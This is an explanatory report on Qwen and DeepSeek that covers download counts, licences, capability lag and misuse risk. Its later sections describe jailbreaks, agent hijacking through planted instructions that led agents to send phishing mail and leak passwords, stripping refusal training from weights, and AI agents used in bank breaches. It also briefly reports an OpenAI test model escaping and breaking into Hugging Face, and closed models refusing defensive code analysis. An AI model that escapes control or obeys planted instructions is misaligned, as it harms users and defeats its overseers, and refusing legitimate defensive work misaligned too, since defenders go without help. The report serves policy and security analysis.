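# Qwen, DeepSeek and the debate over open-weight AI models

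## How did two Hangzhou developers come to lead the use of open-weight models?

Qwen and DeepSeek are two Chinese families of large language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code in answer to a prompt. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops Qwen. DeepSeek comes from a much smaller company of the same name, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. Both companies are based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and both let anyone download many of their models for free. During 2025 Qwen became the most downloaded family of such models in the world, while DeepSeek had the largest share of downloads among the biggest models.

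A downloaded model is essentially a file of weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines, study it and alter it. A closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, and outsiders can only send it requests. "Open-weight" is also a looser term than "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also asks AI developers for detailed information about their training data, which many popular models now lack. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

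Open weights let other people make derivative models by training or adapting the original further. In November 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026), Deep Cogito released what was then the leading American open-weight model, an adapted DeepSeek V3. Another way to build on a model is distillation, which means training a second model on its outputs to pass on some of its abilities. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several of its neighbour's Qwen models on answers from its own R1.

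R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a fraction of its weights for each piece of text, 37 billion out of 671 billion. This greatly reduces the computation needed for each answer. But the operator still needs enough memory to hold all the weights, and an ordinary computer doesn't have that much.

### Many sizes and a few giants

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 in sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, or weights. The smallest could run on a student's laptop and the largest on a company's server. *The ATOM Report* (2026), by Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, tracks the use of open language models and dates Qwen's rise as a base for derivatives to this release. The report grew out of a campaign for more American open models, so Lambert and Brand have a cause to argue, but they publish the list of models they follow.

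DeepSeek instead put its effort into a few very large models. It released V3 in December 2024. That month, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one for the first time on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. R1 followed in January 2025 and added reasoning, working through a problem in writing before answering. Hugging Face credits R1 with prompting Chinese companies to release models openly. Baidu, a large search company, for example, published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models and other items in 2025.

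Alibaba answered quickly, releasing Qwen2.5-Max on 28 January. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, later said that engineers had cancelled their New Year travel and slept in the office until they had a competitive model, according to Interconnect's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, the same month as Meta's Llama 4, and eventually grew to 66 models. Qwen3.5 followed in February 2026 and DeepSeek V4 in April.

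The licences loosened over the same months. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, a software licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution with few conditions. It limited the 3-billion-parameter version to non-commercial research, and companies with more than 100 million monthly users needed its permission to use the 72-billion one. DeepSeek released V3's weights under its own licence, which prohibited certain uses, but then released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Alibaba released every open size of Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Permissive licences became normal in China. Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59% had the Apache licence and 22% the MIT licence, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026),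 although some recent large releases have stricter terms.

Hugging Face largely credits R1's licence for the model's rapid adoption in commercial products. That is plausible, but a free licence can't fully explain why Qwen and DeepSeek came to lead. Meta's Llama led the field into 2025 under Meta's own corporate licence, and the French developer Mistral lost its early lead even though its best-known model was under Apache 2.0. The pace of releases probably mattered at least as much. In its spring survey of the site, Hugging Face (2026) estimated that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, and Meta released little after Llama 4.

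There is little evidence that being in Hangzhou helped the two companies take the lead. Hugging Face's history of the year after R1 mentions the city only as DeepSeek's location, and *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) mentions it only as Alibaba's. The two companies pushed each other and reused each other's work, but they could have done so from different cities.

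### The ATOM count

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting. They count every request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. They assign each model to the region where its developer is headquartered.

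China passed the United States on this count in late July 2025. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the Chinese total rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, while the American total rose from 177 million to 723 million. Europe's total reached 163 million. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million, and six months later it had 942.1 million to Llama's 476 million.

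The data source changes close to the crossing point. Up to July 2025 the series uses figures that Hugging Face supplied for six large developers, and Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from them. From August onwards it uses their own daily records, with the spikes left in. Some of the later widening may therefore come from bursts of automated traffic that the earlier filter would have caught. The direction of the trend still looks reliable, because the share of new derivatives based on Chinese models also rose, from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

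China's lead depends on Qwen, which accounts for about 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese developers together had roughly 208 million downloads, far below the American figure and not much above the European one. The imbalance was even greater among new derivatives in February 2026, 69% of which were based on Qwen.

DeepSeek's total was only 128.2 million downloads in January 2026, when it had just overtaken Mistral. It is strongest among the largest models. Lambert and Brand find that it has 47% of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters, the one size class where Qwen has no significant lead. Qwen has 44% of downloads among models below 10 billion parameters. Models that small account for about three quarters of all the downloads Lambert and Brand count, so overall totals favour a developer whose small models are popular.

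### Why the counts disagree

Longpre and colleagues also used Hugging Face data but found a far narrower gap. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models less than a year old, and American developers had 15.8%. The study covers every kind of model, including image generators. The researchers used Hugging Face's internal records to count each user at most once a day for each model, which removes many repeated automatic requests. Downloads of a repackaged model count toward whoever repackaged it, so unaffiliated users and international online groups together account for 57.6%.

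The two Hangzhou developers are also in the opposite order, with DeepSeek's own account at 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's at 4.6%. A once-a-day rule should lower Qwen's count more than DeepSeek's, because programs download small models repeatedly, but the earlier dates and the treatment of repackaged copies could also explain part of the difference.

The press has also reported much larger shares from the same project. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gave China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%, and Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put the Chinese share above 45%. Praas and colleagues took their figure from the project's public dashboard, which uses raw download counts without the once-a-day rule, and The Decoder's numbers almost certainly come from there too. The Decoder's numbers include 2.7 billion downloads for China alone, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion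 worldwide over five years. Longpre and colleagues describe the dashboard's results as "slightly different" from their own, which is hard to reconcile with the difference between 17.1% and 44.2%.

Hugging Face's spring survey put the Chinese share at 41% over the past year. The survey's text doesn't include a comparable American figure, but daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* attributes a figure of 36.5% to it, for February 2025 to February 2026. Together, those shares leave 22.5% for everybody else, less than half of what Longpre and colleagues assigned to unaffiliated users and online groups alone. Hugging Face must have counted independent uploads differently from Longpre and colleagues, so the difference between 17.1% and 41% can't be taken as growth.

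The largest download figure comes from Alibaba, which announced more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in an emailed statement in August 2026. Hugging Face had just counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for the first seven months of the year, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's figure is 47% higher than Hugging Face's, and it isn't clear what period it covers. Rai, writing for Bloomberg, reported the 3 billion as the total for "the past six months", while eWeek took it as a cumulative total across all platforms. The second reading would include downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for distributing models, which Hugging Face can't count.

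The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* found the same pattern in derivatives, where Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 and Hugging Face counted 151,448. The total depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. In March 2026 Hugging Face had counted 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag was included. Qwen ranks first in 2026 by all of the competing totals, but Hugging Face's number is the better starting point for judging the size of its lead.

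### From downloads to use

All of these figures count file transfers, which are a poor measure of users. Software teams run automatic tests many times a day, and each test may download a model again. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests keep downloading an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Small models suit such tests best. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese report on Hugging Face's summer survey, models below 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads to date among models of known size, and those above 100 billion accounted for 1%. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

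By contrast, download counts can understate the use of large models. A cloud company can download R1 once, store a copy and serve it to millions of customers, but Hugging Face records only one download. The counts therefore probably overstate Qwen's use and understate DeepSeek's. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, in a later revision, warns against treating national download shares as a measure of geopolitical strength or commercial value.

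DeepSeek led on a different measure, usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter records how many tokens, or fragments of text, each model processes. By Lambert and Brand's figures, the Chinese share of open-model tokens there rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025, and DeepSeek still had 31.1% in January 2026, just ahead of the phone maker Xiaomi at 27.2%. Xiaomi had no share before its December release.

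These shares cover only the ten most used open models each month, because that is all the data OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand. Their figure of zero for Meta in August 2025 means that no Llama model made the top ten. The cutoff could also substantially understate the share of a family like Qwen, whose use is spread over dozens of models. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter for their own study but decided against it because its customers are a narrow group and its figures are skewed towards models with no other paid service. OpenRouter's data is better evidence of what cost-conscious developers try than of what companies run in private.

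Lambert and Brand also tried to repair the download count itself. Their Relative Adoption Metric compares a new model only with models of similar size. They sort models into seven size classes, rank the most popular ones in each class by their downloads a fixed number of days after release, and use the tenth-highest figure as a cutoff:

score = the model's downloads after *t* days ÷ the cutoff for its size class after *t* days

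They chose the tenth place rather than the average because one very popular model can raise a class's average tenfold. Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, against a cutoff of 500,000 for its class, so it scored 4.8. DeepSeek V3.2 had 114,000 after 30 days, against a cutoff of about 219,000 for the largest models, and scored 0.52. Its score stayed below 1 at every checkpoint up to 90 days, while some American models did far better in their own classes.

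The DeepSeek result is somewhat suspect. V3.2 had 648,000 downloads at 90 days, yet Lambert and Brand's list for 23 May 2026 shows it at 16 million, the fourth-highest total in its class. Either many users came to it late or automated requests inflated the number, and the metric does not show which. Comparing models of similar size removes the advantage of being small, but it does not correct for test systems that fetch one model of a given size and ignore another, or for the cloud company that keeps a single stored copy.

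Derivative counts are somewhat harder to inflate by accident, because someone has to make and upload each model, although Lambert and Brand did find spam among derivatives in June 2024. Qwen has a large lead on this measure. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reported a South Korean think tank's count of 1,845 models that accounts in the country had published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Qwen was the base for 864 of them, or 46.8%, and all other Chinese models together were the base for about 2.5%. Ma's newspaper, the *Global Times*, belongs to the Chinese state, but the study was Korean and *The Korea Times* had reported it first. Qwen has become a common starting point for people who build their own models, in a way that DeepSeek has not. DeepSeek mainly attracted people who wanted a large, capable model that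 someone else would run for them.

### The position in late 2026

That lead has weakened. According to Tunguz, a venture investor, first place in open-model token use passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi, and has changed again with each wave of releases. In mid-2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, as 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, and DeepSeek shared the list with Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Zhipu. By the end of the year the strongest downloadable model came from Moonshot, in Beijing.

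Qwen's position among developers is firmer. Hugging Face reported more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives in its autumn survey, which 凤凰网 covered in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model that Alibaba released in August under Apache 2.0, received over 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, a record for the site.

Alibaba has been less open with its top models. In July 2026 it previewed a version of Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters and claimed that only one American model was better, but it published neither test results nor weights at the time, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed. Alibaba says the new model beats Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship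 AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

Alibaba had withheld the weights of some flagship Qwen models before Qwen4-Max, so *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) is only partly right to present the closed weights as a break with earlier flagships. Alibaba never released the weights of Qwen2.5-Max, finished on the eve of the 2025 New Year, and it kept Qwen3-Max closed later that year. It did publish the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in February 2026. The "Max" models have been for paying customers, while most of the rest are free to download. Qwen built its lead in downloads on models a small fraction of the size of Qwen3.5, so closing the largest ones has very little effect on that lead.

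## Do these models make misuse and security failures more likely?

Most security worries about open-weight models start from the fact that a developer can't take back weights it has released, as DeepSeek has with V4. Alibaba can still decide whether to release the weights of Qwen4-Max. The worries concern three separate harms, and a model can do badly on one and well on another. Someone may download a model to misuse it, for instance to break into computers. A company may build a product on a model that outsiders can trick into acting against the company or its customers. And a model may give slanted answers on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, or refuse to discuss them.

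### How a dangerous ability spreads

The first argument against releasing the weights of very capable models is that the developer loses control of them. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, add filters when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explained in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it. Doing so for a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

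If a closed model gains a dangerous ability and an open-weight model matches it some months later, anyone who can afford to run the open model then has the ability without the safeguards. AISI treats this delay, the capability lag, as preparation time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act first.

Refusals do little to slow testers, even when nobody has removed them. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but too few to impede the testing. The Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The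 nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from the same model on offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attackers and hired security testers do much the same work, so a model that reacts mainly to stated bad intent will fail to refuse many harmful requests.

Moonshot, also in Beijing, measured how well its Kimi K3.1 Pro model could write working exploits and reduced that ability before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That amounts to an admission by a Chinese developer that misuse is a real problem and refusals won't solve it. Removing an ability should last longer than training a model not to use it, but anyone with the weights can train the model further. Maier's account relies on the company's own launch post.

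Running the largest models still takes powerful hardware. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.4 terabytes of storage even after heavy compression. But an attacker can rent servers, and hosted access is cheap. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5.

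### Measuring the lag

CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. Its method comes from exam scoring, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

It follows that a given gap in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times higher. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. (In later reports CAISI equates 400 points with ten times the odds, which would make the factor about 14.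 The "triple" is evidently rounded.)

CAISI measures a model's lag by finding when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's published results implied a lag of only about two months, because they put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates differ largely because of the choice of tests. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a largely private test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

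CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, and developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. But CAISI also chose to weight five subjects equally, and another evaluator could reasonably weight them differently.

Others have since measured the lag differently. AISI looked only at hacking, using short tasks and long simulated attacks. The research group Epoch AI has published a cyber estimate, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, and another based on an index of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

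| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five subjects combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
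| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | Leading models | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Some of the spread arises because the estimates cover different models. Raschka's three-month figure is for a Moonshot model released half a year after V4 Pro, so it doesn't measure DeepSeek's lag. The lag also varies by subject, but not in a consistent direction. Epoch found a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a four-month-old American model at hacking and a six-month-old one overall.

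Open models seem to have a harder time catching up on long tasks. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when new. On that test, DeepSeek therefore lagged the best closed models by more than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months. AISI treats its long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

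AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. It warned against assuming the gap would keep narrowing, because two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had made unusually large jumps in April. Those jumps may partly explain why Epoch's October figure is longer.

Among open models, those from the Beijing companies Z.ai and Moonshot have the strongest hacking results, ahead of Qwen and DeepSeek, which are both developed in Hangzhou. Qwen's enormous download figures are a poor measure of this risk, because most of the downloads are of small models and the proliferation argument depends on the most capable model that anyone can get.

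### What an open model adds

Defenders of open release reply that what matters is marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools, including closed models. Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 give this reply some support. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the two institutes estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. But four publicly available closed models had also completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts. On a separate benchmark of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models averaged 20.

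The testers switched off the safeguards that surround the closed American models as a service, so that they could measure the models' full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. An attacker therefore has to choose between a weaker model that will attempt the attack and a stronger one that may refuse. This means the comparison understates the risk Kimi K3 adds, by an amount that depends on how well the American models' safeguards work.

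The marginal-risk reply is weakest when an open model matches one that the public can't get, such as Mythos Preview, which its developer held back from general release as too dangerous. The House committees report that only five months later, an American developer found Z.ai's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. That developer competes with Z.ai, so its finding needs outside confirmation. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Existing tools don't obviously give ordinary criminals that ability.

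Evidence from real crimes is harder to interpret. In late September and early October 2026, breaches at at least seven South Korean banks and other financial firms exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the targets included at least nine banks.

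The American security company CrowdStrike connected a campaign against these firms to an attacker using ARTEX, a free Chinese program in which an AI model looks for weaknesses in a network. The main model behind it was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The attacker's identity and the full extent of the thefts were still unconfirmed as of 8 October, according to *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026).

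South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people hack easily without special skills. The case shows that a DeepSeek model was used in a serious crime, but not that open weights made the crime possible. ARTEX also works with ChatGPT and Claude, and the attacker supplemented DeepSeek with GLM-5.3, the American model Grok 4.6 and Claude. It is also unclear from news accounts whether the attacker ran a private copy of DeepSeek's model or used a hosted service. If the model was hosted, the provider could in principle have noticed the attack and cut off the account, much as OpenAI or Anthropic could.

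CrowdStrike later found ARTEX in an unrelated spying campaign, again used with DeepSeek and another commercial model (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). ARTEX's web page tells people not to use it against real systems, but attackers have evidently done so anyway. China's foreign ministry did not immediately answer questions about the bank breaches.

The same lack of restrictions can help defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to examine some of the malicious code. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed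 providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), emphasises that open weights also let a company keep its data on its own machines. AISI adds that nobody else can change or withdraw the model a company depends on, and that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires the weights. Most of these benefits don't depend on a model being good at writing exploits, so Moonshot's approach could preserve much of the value while lowering the risk, although a model with weaker hacking skills might have been less useful to Hugging Face.

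Some critics of restrictions accept that dangerous abilities will spread and conclude that holding models back is futile. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, told Hall that restricting American developers would not stop attackers from getting comparable models elsewhere. If they are right, the risk is no smaller, but the lag is mainly useful as time for repairs, which is also how AISI uses it.

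### The risk to those who build on a model

A company that builds an AI agent on DeepSeek or Qwen may be attacked even if no one there misuses the model. Agents read emails, documents and web pages for their users, and in agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in that material to take over the agent. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the person talking to the model gets it to answer requests that its training should make it refuse.

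In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents on the leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

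The announcement deserves some scepticism. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and CAISI did the work under a presidential plan that called for it to examine Chinese models. A figure like "12 times" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 12 times a very small risk may still be small. But CAISI has also published results that don't suit Washington. Although it found in 2025 that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average, it reported in May 2026 that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

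According to its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, but for the security tests it used American models with their services' protective filters switched on. The tests are a fair measure of what a company gets if it downloads a Chinese model and adds no safeguards, but they don't isolate the quality of the models themselves. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services might perform differently. A company can add its own filters, limit what its agent may do, and run it in an isolated computing environment. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model.

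The 2025 numbers are too old to describe current Chinese models. GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried in July 2026. When CAISI used an automated system to devise new attacks, the model held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers to malicious requests less detailed. It still answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore score better than DeepSeek did in 2025. A company choosing a model should look at tests of that model and version, because GLM's improvement is no evidence that Qwen or DeepSeek has improved as well.

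### Slanted answers

CAISI's 2025 evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The agency was under instructions to look for malign foreign influence, and the result depends on which statements it chose and which it judged misleading. The comparison also does not measure how often a model refuses to discuss a subject.

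The practical harm depends heavily on what people use a model for. A program that sorts invoices will rarely need to describe Taiwan's legal status, but a homework helper or a news summariser may do so daily. The House committees worry that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, so that people receive its answers without knowing their source. That concern applies especially to a family like Qwen, which has many derivatives, although CAISI's fourfold figure is for DeepSeek alone.

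Open weights offer a partial remedy. Researchers can ask a fixed copy of the model the same questions as often as they like and publish results that others can check, and developers can retrain a model if they find its answers slanted. Outsiders testing a closed model have to use a service that its owner can change between questions.

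## Does open release bring China influence, and what does Beijing say it wants?

The Chinese government was promoting open-source AI years before Qwen or DeepSeek existed, at first for domestic reasons. According to the Stanford brief by Meinhardt and colleagues, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 presented open source as a way for universities, companies and the state to pool their strengths. The "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, a government plan for spreading AI through the economy, continued this approach by encouraging academic institutions to count open-source contributions alongside publications when assessing research.

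Beijing presents open source to foreign audiences as a matter of fairness. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 both promote open-source AI and stress countries' "equal rights to develop and use AI". Meinhardt and colleagues see an implicit but clear contrast with the United States, since Beijing portrays export controls and closed models as barriers to sharing AI's benefits. In dealings with African governments through the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation, Beijing has described shared open models and help with AI infrastructure as tools for local development.

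Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026. Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that he pledged support for open-source models, offered AI as an "international public good" and warned of "new historical injustices" if access remained unequal. China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which many analysts see as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, AI and critical minerals. Chinese state media accused Washington of trying to erect an "AI Iron Curtain".

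Much of the official wording is vague, and a general promise to share AI doesn't specify which weights Alibaba or DeepSeek should publish. But it does make publishing politically safer for them, and it would make it more embarrassing for Beijing to stop them later.

### How much the state contributed

DeepSeek is the strongest counterexample to the idea that Beijing planned the success of Chinese open models. Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for the company, and Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that it broke through with little if any direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted wide attention among AI developers. The state also became a significant user of DeepSeek's models only after the company had succeeded. According to a March 2025 report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite, at least 72 local government agencies had built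 the models into their systems.

The state has mostly helped open-weight developers indirectly. Its education policy and public research money produced many engineers, and it supported the building of computing centres that AI companies could use. More recently, some local governments have begun to offer money and other help to organisations that work with open-source communities.

The House committees that investigated Chinese models see a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Their report quotes an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the committees, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading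 Chinese developers sustain heavy losses while charging prices that American companies struggle to match.

The quotations are good evidence that some people in Chinese state institutions want other countries to depend on Chinese AI, but weaker evidence that companies publish weights for that reason. Alibaba has a commercial motive, because it can give away Qwen and sell customers the cloud computing to run it. Publishing weights also earns a developer credibility with researchers abroad. A state plan and a business plan could both start with free models and introduce stricter terms later, so that sequence alone can't show which plan a company is following.

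State money also reaches some developers more than others. Z.ai's investors include state entities, but DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" while covering an earlier congressional report. That description seems to conflict with the Stanford finding unless indirect help, such as publicly funded engineering degrees, counts as a subsidy.

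For foreign users, past subsidies matter less than the state's current control. An article in Lawfare argues that Chinese companies align with government priorities because they depend on resources, and that tighter American export controls make them more dependent. Some DeepSeek executives reportedly face travel restrictions. A company that never took public money still has to obey Chinese law, so the Stanford finding about DeepSeek's origins is little reassurance about its future.

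### From free models to influence

Open models might bring China influence in several ways, starting with goodwill. A free model that is good enough and cheap to run appeals to countries that can't afford to build their own. The United States strengthened that appeal in June 2026 when it ordered an end to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced closed models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Nobody could have disabled downloaded copies of Qwen this way. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable.

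Open release may bring influence more through developers' habits than through their gratitude. When developers build their tools and derivative models around one model family, it can become a technical standard without any formal decision. Qwen comes closest, as the base for more than two thirds of new derivatives in early 2026. Alibaba benefits most, because its next model will probably work with software written for the last one. Beijing gains less directly, since adapting a tool to Qwen places developers under no political obligation.

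Governments and companies also negotiate formal standards in international bodies, where makers of widely used models may have more say. Beijing evidently cares about this. The new AI export controls it proposed in October 2026 offered automatic licences for technology exports involved in international standard-setting, according to a commerce ministry interview in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). There is still no good evidence that Qwen's popularity has changed a standards body's decision.

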